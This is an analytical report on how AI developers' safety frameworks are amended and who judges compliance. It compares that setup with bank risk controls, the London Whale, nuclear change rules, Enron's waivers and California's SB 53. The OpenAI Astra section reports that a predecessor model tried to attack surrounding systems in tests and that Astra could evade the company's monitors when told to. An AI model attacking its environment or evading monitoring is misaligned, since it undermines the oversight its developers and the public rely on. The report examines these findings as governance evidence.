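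Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read an early draft. He told Time that he liked the new reporting but feared that, without binary thresholds, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. He took the move as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities, and Anthropic was conceding roughly the same thing.

Another objection to the argument about competitors is that Anthropic already had them in 2023, so its promise to pause alone always meant pausing while they carried on. If that was worth promising then, the mere existence of competitors can't be the reason to drop it. Anthropic's best answer is that it had expected its example to lead to similar promises elsewhere or to laws, and by 2026 it could see how far the results had fallen short. That lesson would justify an amendment even if nobody stood to gain from it.

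A pause had also become much more expensive as the company grew. Both developments favored the same amendment at the same time, so an outsider can't tell from the date which mattered more. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the promise stops encouraging early security work once staff expect the company not to keep it.

No model is known to have been held up by the rule that February. Crossing the threshold for entry-level research would have required the written case and the existing security standard, not a pause. The rule might have required a pause later, for a more capable model that needed protections Anthropic could not yet build. On the public evidence, the executives removed the obligation before it could delay a model. That is better than removing it in the week of a release, but it still leaves outsiders without the protection.

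Version 3.0 set its threshold for AI research at the point where AI would compress two years of progress into one, which readers soon found ambiguous. It could have meant doubling the speed at which AI improves overall, or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic chose overall progress. That is probably the harder threshold to reach, since doubling researchers' output does not double progress if they lack the computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the substance. The company may well have meant this all along, but the people who decided what the words had meant would also have to apply them. To their credit, they made the clarification in a published amendment within six weeks. The same update stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though a company can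 do that without a policy.

In April, Anthropic also made the first revision to its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals executives can change more easily than the policy. It replaced the goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects because it had launched them, and it reported completing another goal. A flexible document ought to work this way, but the harder case will come when Anthropic first misses an important goal.

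In version 3.3 of its policy, released in May, Anthropic revised the threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" but did not say whether the change would reclassify any model. To tell whether the rule became tighter or looser, a reader has to compare the two texts and guess how the company would have applied the old one.

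### OpenAI's first Critical model

The Astra case of August and September 2026 differs from the others because part of the rule had not been written. OpenAI's 2025 framework described safeguards for models at the High level in some detail. For Critical models, it required only that OpenAI "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

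Late on August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and also judged the safeguards good enough for release. Customers got the model 27 days after the first announcement.

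The final decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, but OpenAI says only that "we" decided in its public posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also notes that the company did not name who made the August decision.

Executives who judge their own compliance do sometimes reach a finding against their company's interests, as OpenAI's did here. A verdict of High would have required less, and OpenAI could have kept testing until after the release.

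It is less clear how much of the restraint came from the framework. The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra was not involved, and gave the company time to harden the systems where it trains models. The Critical finding led to further controls, including monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. A company with no framework might also have paused after such a breach, with legislators writing letters and reporters asking questions.

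OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watched. Until then, the company had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools, and it was not monitoring the model that reached Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was also a judgement by the company about its own safeguards, and outsiders learned that it was wrong only because the model attacked another company.

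#### Was there a new framework before the release?

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on August 18 but had not published a new version when it released Astra. Its September 1 post still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 announcement, and the safety report released with the model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), applied what it called the "current" framework. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 did not include a new version.

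This did not clearly breach the framework. OpenAI had written that it "expected" to update the framework first, which is a forecast. The instruction to halt is firmer, but it applied only until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. The text does not require OpenAI to put those safeguards in the framework or publish them beforehand. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it stopped the work that failed its new controls, defined stronger controls, and had them in place before it concluded that Astra was Critical.

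A stricter reader would answer that OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August, when it already suspected the model was Critical. On August 28, it also restarted the large training run it had paused, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before telling the public that the current version was Critical. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development on August 7 and resumed only after writing the missing standard.

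Whichever reading is right, the same leadership supplied the missing standard and judged whether the company met it, all within about four weeks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests that gave a model the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, the predecessor tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did.

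These are large improvements. But under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and the September 1 post reports the 91.5% without saying what score would have been too low. The result would have failed a 95% threshold and passed a 90% one. If the company had published a Critical standard in, say, 2025, its executives would have had to make the model meet it. Instead, they could choose the threshold after seeing the model. Nothing suggests that they did this dishonestly, but nobody outside the company can check.

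When OpenAI launched Astra, it also disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that in some tests it could evade the company's monitors when told to. Monitoring was one of the protections that justified the release. OpenAI responded that Astra was much less inclined to misbehave, and said the company would keep studying the problem.

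The system card contains another judgement that outsiders might question. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out a roughly comparable ability in a different model. OpenAI's conclusion would be more worrying if it had spared the company work, but it had no practical effect, because a High rating would have required only security controls that Astra already needed for its cyber abilities.

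#### The preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in late July, about a week before the Critical finding. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for each risk, but OpenAI disputes that this amounts to disbanding the team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

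Placing specialists closer to the engineers may help them spot problems sooner, as The Next Web acknowledges, but no single team then has the whole picture. The reorganisation had not weakened the company's ability to produce unwelcome findings by August 6. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people who made the finding had presumably been working on Astra before the reorganisation.

### Did combined roles cause any of these changes?

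Suppose Larkfield's executives shorten their list of twenty protections. An outsider could attribute this to combined roles only if four things were true: (1) the old rule was about to delay a known model, (2) the people who judged compliance also started the change, (3) the change removed exactly the protections the company lacked, and (4) someone with the same knowledge but no stake in the release would have refused the change, or at least asked for more.

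The second of these conditions is true of every amendment described here, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has ever tried another arrangement. It therefore cannot help distinguish a convenient amendment from a sound one. The last condition is never directly visible, so the table uses only the other two.

| Episode | Direction | Was the rule about to delay a known model? | Did the change remove what the company lacked? |
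|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024, test interval | Looser | Not as far as is known | Yes, but the company was only three days late |
| OpenAI, April 2025, clause on rivals | Looser | No, though High models were close | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025, insiders | Looser | Yes, Claude Opus 4, if the company could not meet the old wording | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026, promise to pause | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Not as far as is known | No missing safeguard is known |
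| Anthropic, May 2026, weapons threshold | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026, Astra | Stricter in practice, text unchanged | Yes, and it did delay Astra | No, the company added safeguards |

The May 2025 footnote comes closest to the pattern, but it is not known whether Anthropic's security already met the old wording. If it fell short, the footnote would fit the pattern well, though the board also approved the change and so shares the responsibility. If it met the old wording, the amendment gained the company nothing that week and there is no ground for the suspicion.

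Astra is the best evidence on the other side. Under OpenAI's rules, the executives could have raised the Critical threshold above Astra without a board vote, but they left it alone and accepted a delay. However, the delay was less than a month, and raising the threshold just after the Hugging Face breach would have drawn heavy criticism. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a year-long delay when there had been no recent breach.

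Several amendments tightened the rules, including the threshold for state weapons programmes that Anthropic added in March 2025 and the Trust's new powers over outside review. There may be a pattern in which rules were tightened and which were loosened. Most of the tightening concerned reporting, review, or abilities that models did not yet have, while the loosening concerned duties that were already burdensome or soon would be, such as frequent testing, protection against insiders, and pausing. Astra is the main exception. With so few cases, the pattern justifies little more than watching the next few amendments.

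The record is also lopsided because the companies supplied most of it, and it leaves out lenient interpretations that nobody wrote down. One such interpretation did become public in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and with it California law, by releasing a coding model without a safeguard against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that it had to provide that safeguard only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was unclear. The framework mentions such autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the next column, which lists the safeguard, does not include that condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, and under that reading the release complied with the framework.

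Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how frameworks change. METR's comparison of twelve companies covers what their texts have in common, but not why any of them was amended. Walters's method for federal rules would transfer quite easily, since software can count "must" and "may" in every version of every framework to show whether the texts are becoming more permissive overall. To learn whether executives loosen rules when the rules constrain the company, a researcher would have to match each amendment with the models then in training and with what the company had concluded about them under the old text. Information about which models were in training is partly public after each release, but the conclusions are mostly in the companies' own files.

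## How do banks and nuclear operators keep rule changes apart from compliance, and does it work?

Banks and nuclear plants faced Larkfield's problem long before AI developers existed. A trader who has reached a risk limit wants a higher limit, and a plant manager with an idle reactor wants a shorter procedure. Banks assign staff who don't share in the trader's profits to check compliance. Nuclear operators can change many of their own procedures, but a federal regulator has to approve the most important changes.

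### How a bank divides the work

The main international guidance for banks is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), which the Committee still lists as current. Under this guidance, senior managers write the compliance policy and make sure that staff follow it. The board approves the policy and assesses at least once a year how well the bank is managing the risk of breaking rules, including laws and its own codes of conduct. A separate compliance function tests whether the bank is following these rules.

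The committee wants this function to be independent in four respects. It should have a formal status, set out in a document that gives it the right to investigate suspected breaches, hire outside experts and report its findings. Its head should not run part of the business or report to somebody who does. Compliance staff should preferably have no other duties, and their pay should not depend on the profits of the business they check. They should be able to see any file, question any employee and go straight to the board when the normal channel fails.

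If the head of compliance leaves, the bank should tell its supervisor and its board why. This makes it harder to quietly remove an inconvenient compliance head.

The committee expects compliance staff to judge whether the bank's procedures are suitable and, where necessary, to "formulate proposals for amendments". In a well-run bank, the same people therefore judge the rules and propose changes to them, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does. The committee wants to keep those people separate from the business. A compliance officer who proposes a looser trading rule gains little from it, and the board still has to approve any change to the compliance policy.

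By this standard, Jared Kaplan's other job as chief science officer was a bigger weakness at Anthropic in October 2024 than his power to propose amendments. The committee's guidance refers to "direct business line responsibilities", which may not cover a head of research, but the overlap is the kind of conflict the guidance is meant to prevent.

The advice on pay transfers less well. The committee accepts pay that depends on the whole bank's performance, presumably because one trading desk rarely affects that much. Larkfield sells access to a handful of models, so a six-month delay to the newest one could affect the value of every employee's shares, including those held by the people who check that model.

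Many banks describe the wider division of work with the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors has promoted. Business units take and manage risks day to day. Risk and compliance staff set standards for those units and monitor whether they follow them. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check the work of both. The Basel Committee also asks banks to separate compliance from audit, so that someone independent reviews the compliance staff.

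Banks often state trading limits as value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a desk has a VaR of $20 million at the usual 95% level, the bank expects it to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

Suppose a bank's board limits the bank's total value at risk (VaR) to $100 million, and a committee under the chief risk officer allots $20 million of it to one trading desk. The risk staff calculate that the desk has reached $23 million and report the breach. The head of the desk can sell positions or request a higher limit, but can't approve the request. The chief risk officer may temporarily raise the desk's limit to $25 million if the bank as a whole stays under $100 million, and only the board can raise the total. Auditors later check whether the risk staff reported the breach on time and whether the right person approved the exception.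 Banks differ in the details, but few would let the desk set its own limit.

| Task | The bank | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rule | Board sets the total, risk committee divides it | Chief executive proposes, board approves |
| Work under the rule | Trading desk | Research and product teams |
| Measure and report a breach | Risk staff | Chief executive |
| Allow an exception | Chief risk officer, or the board for the total | Chief executive |
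| Check the checkers | Internal audit | Nobody named in the framework |

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had all of these layers in 2012 and still lost at least $6.2 billion on a single portfolio. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations documented the loss in a March 2013 report.

The losses came from the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small CIO team in London traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. The portfolio was supposed to protect the bank in a credit crisis. In the first three months of 2012, the team increased the net face value of its contracts from $51 billion to $157 billion. Other traders nicknamed one member of the team, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his positions were so large.

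The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. In mid-January the CIO exceeded its limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, although the traders could have cut their positions instead. Dimon consented by email, writing "I approve". The bank's internal notices about the breach already included a prediction that a new model would soon cut the CIO's measured VaR by 44%.

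A quantitative analyst in the CIO's London office had built that model. He worked for the traders whose risk it would measure, and the bank's own investigation later found that he had never built a VaR model before. Staff ran it on a series of spreadsheets and copied figures between them by hand.

One formula in the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the analyst had meant to divide it by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula gave a change of 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The bank's investigators thought this had probably halved the volatility that the model measured, and so lowered the VaR.

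The bank started using the model at the end of January. The CIO's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The unit was back under its limit without selling anything, and the traders kept buying.

Other warnings did not stop them. The CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April. Another of the bank's measures, which estimated losses over a year instead of a day, showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the CIO wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The final loss was very close to that figure. This must be partly luck, but the measure was a better guide than the VaR.

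The bank disclosed a $2 billion loss on May 10 and went back to the old model the same day. It also corrected the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year the loss had reached $6.2 billion. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

JPMorgan had formally separated the trading from the checking in several places.

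| Separation on paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only top executives could raise the bank's VaR limit | They raised it within days, while expecting a new model to end the breach |
| The CIO had risk officers who were not traders | They reported breaches but did not make the traders sell, and their new chief was still learning the job |
| An independent group had to approve new models | It approved this one under time pressure and missed the errors |
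| A separate group checked the traders' prices | It accepted prices inside a permitted range, and the traders used the favourable end of that range |
| A federal supervisor received the bank's risk reports | It did not question the breaches or the predicted fall in VaR |

The price checks mattered because the traders were hiding losses. The bank later added $660 million to the loss it had reported for the first quarter.

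In Larkfield's terms, the CIO got out of its limit by reinterpretation. Nobody had to amend the $95 million figure, because the bank had changed how it measured risk. One group approved limits and another approved models, but the model reviewers were asked whether the model was sound, not whether the traders should be allowed to take about twice as much risk. Nobody with power over the limit had to answer that second question either.

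Staff also had an honest reason for adopting the new model, since they believed the old one overstated the risk. They may have been partly right, as Anthropic may have been about its replacement test tasks in 2024. But a unit that has just breached a limit will look much harder for faults that make a measurement too strict than for faults that make it too lenient.

This gap was only part of the problem. Dimon and Hogan had full authority over the bank-wide limit, had ample information about the breach and were free to refuse a higher one. If the CIO had kept the old model, they might well have extended the higher limit. Separating the roles gave somebody the chance to say no, but nobody at JPMorgan did so until the losses were public.

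### The nuclear test for changes

American nuclear regulation directly addresses changes to the standard an operator is judged against. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, covers changes that an operator makes to its plant or procedures after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed it. Changes are compared with the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator explained how the plant works and why it is safe. The operator may depart from that description without asking the NRC, unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria, in which case it must get a licence amendment first.

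Suppose a plant's safety report describes operators opening a backup cooling valve within 10 minutes of a certain alarm. The managers want to allow 15 minutes so that operators can confirm a pressure reading first. In an accident, the delay would let the fuel get hotter, and its metal casing, which holds in radioactive material, must stay below 2,200°F. The plant's engineers have a new computer program that calculates the casing's temperature, but the NRC has not approved it for this use. The technical specifications do not mention the 10 minutes, so the engineers go through the eight criteria.

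| The operator needs approval if the change would | The 15-minute procedure |
|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | No, operators open the valve only after an accident starts |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction | No, the valve and pumps do the same work |
| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | No, if the casing stays intact |
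| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | No, for the same reason |
| Make a new type of accident possible | No |
| Make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible | No |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the casing | No by the new program (2,090°F), yes by the old one (2,230°F) |
| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety report | Yes, the program is new and gives a lower temperature |

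The change meets seven of the criteria only because the engineers used the new program, but using that program makes it fail the eighth. The managers can apply for an amendment, persuade the NRC to approve the program, or stay with 10 minutes. If the NRC had already approved the program for this purpose, switching to it would not count as a departure, and the managers could make the change without an amendment.

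The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* recounts the reason NRC staff gave for this strictness in 1997. To judge a change, an operator has to use the same valid method for the plant before and after it. In the example, the old program gives 2,050°F for the 10-minute procedure, and the new one gives 1,920°F. Waiting 15 minutes makes the casing 170 or 180 degrees hotter, depending on the program. Comparing the old program's figure for 10 minutes with the new program's figure for 15 would show a rise of only 40 degrees. JPMorgan's executives made this kind of comparison when they measured a VaR from the new model against a limit that dated from the old one.

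The operator's own staff decide whether a change meets the criteria, but the rule makes them write down their reasons. They must keep records of procedure changes for five years and records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. They must also send the NRC a summary of each evaluation at least every two years. The NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors guidance on which changes need a written evaluation and which need approval in advance. An operator that wrongly skips the approval has broken federal law, and it can't change the test to make the violation acceptable, because the NRC sets the test.

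Larkfield has no such sorting step. Dropping six of twenty protections against theft would presumably increase risk more than minimally, while adding a twenty-first would not, yet both changes go to the same board in the same way. A new method for measuring whether a model "can" break into a network doesn't go to the board at all.

#### Does the test catch what it should?

The NRC's previous rule required approval for a change that raised an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Operators struggled to apply this test consistently, so the NRC replaced it. The current rule allows minimal increases in risk without approval, which leaves engineers to decide what "minimal" means.

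The best-known dispute over that line concerns San Onofre, a plant in southern California. Between 2009 and 2011, its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators, which are heat exchangers full of thin tubes, with ones of a different design. Edison obtained some related licence changes but concluded that the replacement as a whole did not need prior approval. On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked a small amount of radioactive gas, and inspectors then found unexpected wear in thousands of others. Edison closed the plant permanently in June 2013.

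The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation, and NRC staff disagreed about whether Edison should have asked for an amendment. A full review might not have saved the plant, because the manufacturer's computer program had badly underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, and the NRC's reviewers could have accepted its results too. But the case shows that the operator's own screening decides whether anyone outside looks closely, and that inspecting the paperwork afterwards is a weaker check than approving the change beforehand.

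The NRC now wants to give operators more freedom. Its July 2026 proposal, which followed an executive order from President Trump, would change the test to let them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also adopt new methods of evaluation without separate approval, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking the accuracy of such methods. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists the revised test among seventeen key changes in a package that the agency thinks could save itself and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. The public could comment until August 31.

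The NRC's argument for the new treatment of methods is good but limited. In 1999 the agency wanted to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" for methods that made a plant look safer. Computer models have improved greatly since then, and the current rule can discourage an operator from using a more accurate one. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an operator's process for testing its models, tailored to each method, instead of reviewing every model.

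JPMorgan also had an approved process for testing models, but it was weak because the bank ran it itself, under pressure from the unit that wanted the result. A nuclear operator would design its process before knowing which future changes would depend on it, and the regulator would have to accept the process before the operator could use it. That should be considerably better, though the operator would still apply the process to its own models.

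Small increases in risk can add up, as small steps did with Larkfield's three directors, but the proposed nuclear rules cap the total. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, describes the plan and broadly supports it in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). A change could add less than 5 in 10 million to a plant's yearly chance of core damage, as long as the plant's total stayed under 1 in 10,000. A plant that starts at 2 in 100,000 could therefore make about 160 changes, each just under the limit, before reaching the cap. In practice, most changes would add far less.

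The committee was more worried about judgements that cannot be made from numbers alone. An operator would also have to show that the plant still had adequate safety margins and enough backup layers of protection, and the draft guidance gives few criteria for judging either. The committee recommended that NRC staff focus on these judgements in their early audits of what it called "licensee self-approvals", and change the guidance if the audits found problems.

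The proposal also shows that political pressure can loosen a regulator's rule. Unlike a company, the NRC had to publish its reasons and invite objections before changing anything, and the plants that would benefit had no vote.

### Enron's waivers

Banks' limits and the NRC's criteria mostly concern permanent rules and measurements. At Enron, an energy company, the board left a rule in place but exempted one man from it.

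Enron's code of conduct barred its officers from profiting from other businesses that dealt with the company, unless the chairman and chief executive decided that this would not harm Enron. In 1999 the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, wanted to run investment partnerships that would buy assets from Enron and trade with it. He would be on both sides of each deal, expected to seek a high price for Enron's assets as its officer and a low one as head of the partnership. The board approved the first partnership in June 1999 and a second, larger one that October, each time setting the code aside for him.

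On paper, Enron had separated the roles. Fastow asked for the waivers and other people granted them. The directors also attached conditions, mainly that the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer review the deals. An internal investigation led by a new director, William Powers, found in February 2002 that these controls had worked badly. Some of the employees who negotiated for Enron reported to Fastow, so they were bargaining against their own boss. The directors did not press him on how much he was earning from the deals until October 2001, when he told two of them that it was about $45 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

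The partnerships helped Enron hide losses and debt, and without the waivers the code of conduct would have prevented Fastow from running them. The waivers did not cause the collapse on their own, since Enron's accounts were misleading in many other ways. An investor who read Enron's filings carefully could learn that a senior officer ran partnerships that traded with the company, but no rule required Enron to disclose that its board had waived the code to allow this.

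When Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year, it chose to require disclosure of waivers rather than ban them, which led to the SEC rule mentioned earlier. That rule, originally Item 10, is now Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, which American companies use to report important events to investors between their regular reports.

Mondaq's *Disclosure of codes of ethics for senior officers* says a company must report any change to its code of ethics, and must describe any waiver and name the person who received it. The requirement covers the chief executive, the finance chief and the chief accountant or controller, or whoever does those jobs.

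Requiring companies to disclose both amendments and waivers closes a loophole. If they had to disclose only waivers, a board could amend its code, let the finance chief sign a deal the old code prohibited, and then restore the old text. A rule covering only amendments would miss waivers like the one Enron's board granted so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company.

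The SEC also included "implicit" waivers. A company grants one when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does not act within a reasonable time. This covers some cases of quiet reinterpretation. Suppose Larkfield were subject to a similar rule for its safety framework, and its head of security told the chief executive that counting a funded plan as a finished protection broke the Security Standard. If the company then released the model, it would have to disclose a waiver. But the chief executive could reply that "meets" had always included funded plans, so there was no departure to disclose, and nobody outside the company would be in a position to dispute this.

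Compliance Week's *Ethics waivers rare most posted on corporate web sites* found that companies had granted relatively few waivers and had mostly announced them on their own websites instead of filing the form. The prospect of publicity may have deterred boards from granting waivers, as Congress presumably hoped. Alternatively, companies may have written codes so loose that nobody needed a waiver, or failed to recognise implicit waivers when they happened. A count of waivers can't distinguish between these explanations, just as a count of refusals couldn't at Larkfield.

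The rule also requires only disclosure. A company may have no code if it explains why, and a board can grant a waiver if it is willing to disclose it. The New York Stock Exchange went further, requiring that only the board or a board committee grant waivers to directors and executive officers of listed companies. Enron would have met that requirement, because its full board approved Fastow's partnerships.

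### Do banks with stronger risk functions take less risk?

JPMorgan and Enron are famous because their controls failed, so they are a poor sample for judging whether such controls usually help. The most cited study of that broader question is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in 2013 by the finance professors Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They collected data by hand from company filings on how 74 of the largest listed American bank holding companies organised risk management from 1995 to 2010.

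From these they built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive officer and among the bank's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with finance experience. The pay measures are based on the idea that traders will listen to someone the bank treats as important.

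During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had smaller losses on their shares' worst trading days, fewer bad loans, and higher profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also followed by a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next.

It is harder to say whether the strong risk function caused this. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer may not be the reason for the safer lending. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but not the effect of a new chief executive who brings in both a stronger risk officer and safer lending in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli recognised that a bank's underlying attitude to risk could explain part of the pattern.

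The index also bears only indirectly on the question about AI companies, because it measures how senior the risk officer is but not who can raise a limit or approve a new model. A bank could score well even if its chief executive raised limits by email. JPMorgan, which came out of the 2008 crisis with a reputation for careful risk management, shows how much can go wrong despite a good structure.

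A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid comes closer to the question of combined roles. It found that, during the financial crisis, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This fits the Basel Committee's insistence that risk officers have access to the board. But the study measures financial performance in one unusual period, and the same doubt applies, since a board that wants a direct line to its risk officer probably pays closer attention to risk in other ways.

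The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of one part of the design, because it required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, including banks that had chosen not to. In the 2021 working paper *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, René Stulz and three colleagues found that setting up such a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average.

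This contradicts Ellul and Yerramilli less than it seems to. Their index gave higher scores to committees that met often and had experienced members, whereas the law could only require that a committee exist. Stulz and his colleagues also suggest that even a good risk committee may not reduce risk, because it helps the board get the amount of risk it wants, and a well-informed board may want a lot. A more independent risk function would then bring the bank's risk closer to what its directors intended, which lowers risk only if the executives had been taking more than the directors wanted.

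## Do AI laws require the roles to be separated?

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks but let each company decide who may change the text. None of these laws gives a regulator the power to approve changes, whereas a nuclear operator needs federal approval for its most important ones. The European Union's code of practice goes further by describing how to keep the job of monitoring risk away from executives who run research or products, but it also lets each company choose who approves its amendments.

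### California makes the current text binding

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten subjects, including "revisiting and updating" the framework and the internal governance that ensures the company carries it out. The statute does not prescribe any particular governance, so it would probably be enough for Larkfield to write that its chief executive judges compliance and proposes every change.

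A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. Dropping six of Larkfield's twenty protections surely qualifies, but in closer cases the company decides first whether a change is material. Anthropic called its May 2025 change to the insider footnote, which predated the law, a "minor revision".

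A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a release that ignored six protections might count as one or six. A public lawsuit could also cost the company far more in lost customers than in penalties.

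For Larkfield, it becomes illegal to openly breach the Security Standard, or to waive it for one model unless the framework allows waivers. Interpreting the standard loosely becomes risky, because the attorney general may disagree with the interpretation. But the chief executive can still propose a shorter list on Monday, get the board's approval and release the model on Tuesday, as long as Larkfield publishes the new list and its reasons within 30 days.

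Customers could therefore use the model for four weeks before anyone outside the company learned that the rule had changed. The SEC's rule on codes of ethics gives companies four business days to disclose a change. SB 53 also does not specify which version binds a developer that has adopted a new text but not yet published it.

The earlier example showed that a higher penalty for breach does little when the policy is easy to amend. SB 53 makes amending somewhat harder, because Larkfield has to give a reason and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the chief executive wrote that the six protections were useless when her security team's tests showed that they worked, the justification could be illegal. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a sincere but debatable argument would not break this rule.

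Unlike a company with a purely voluntary policy, Larkfield also can no longer withdraw its framework. And since the framework has to describe how the company updates it, Larkfield must follow that update procedure too. If the procedure requires a board vote, a chief executive who skipped the vote would probably put Larkfield in breach. This applies the principle from *United States v. Nixon* to a company. The directors could still vote to remove the requirement for a board vote.

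The attorney general can't see inside Larkfield, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of the worst incidents when they report a violation with reasonable cause. Larkfield's head of security would probably qualify, and she could tell the attorney general that only fourteen protections were finished. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. That partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy on complaints about the chief executive.

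### Who decides what a framework means?

The watchdog group's complaint about OpenAI's coding model in February 2026 disputed how OpenAI had interpreted its own unclear rule. OpenAI decided what the rule meant while also wanting to release the model. The watchdog could publicise its disagreement but could not sue, so OpenAI's interpretation stands unless the attorney general brings a case.

A judge who did hear such a case would have little guidance. SB 53 provides for liberal interpretation of the statute itself but has no rule for interpreting a company's framework. A judge might defer to the developer, as courts deferred to agencies under *Auer*, or might read an unclear sentence against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. The second approach would give drafters a strong reason to be precise, an incentive Manning thought agencies lacked. But it would also penalise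 honest oversights, and developers might respond by promising less.

The good-faith exemption covers a developer's statements, such as a public claim to have followed its framework, but not a failure to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misread its own rule could still owe a penalty.

### New York and Illinois

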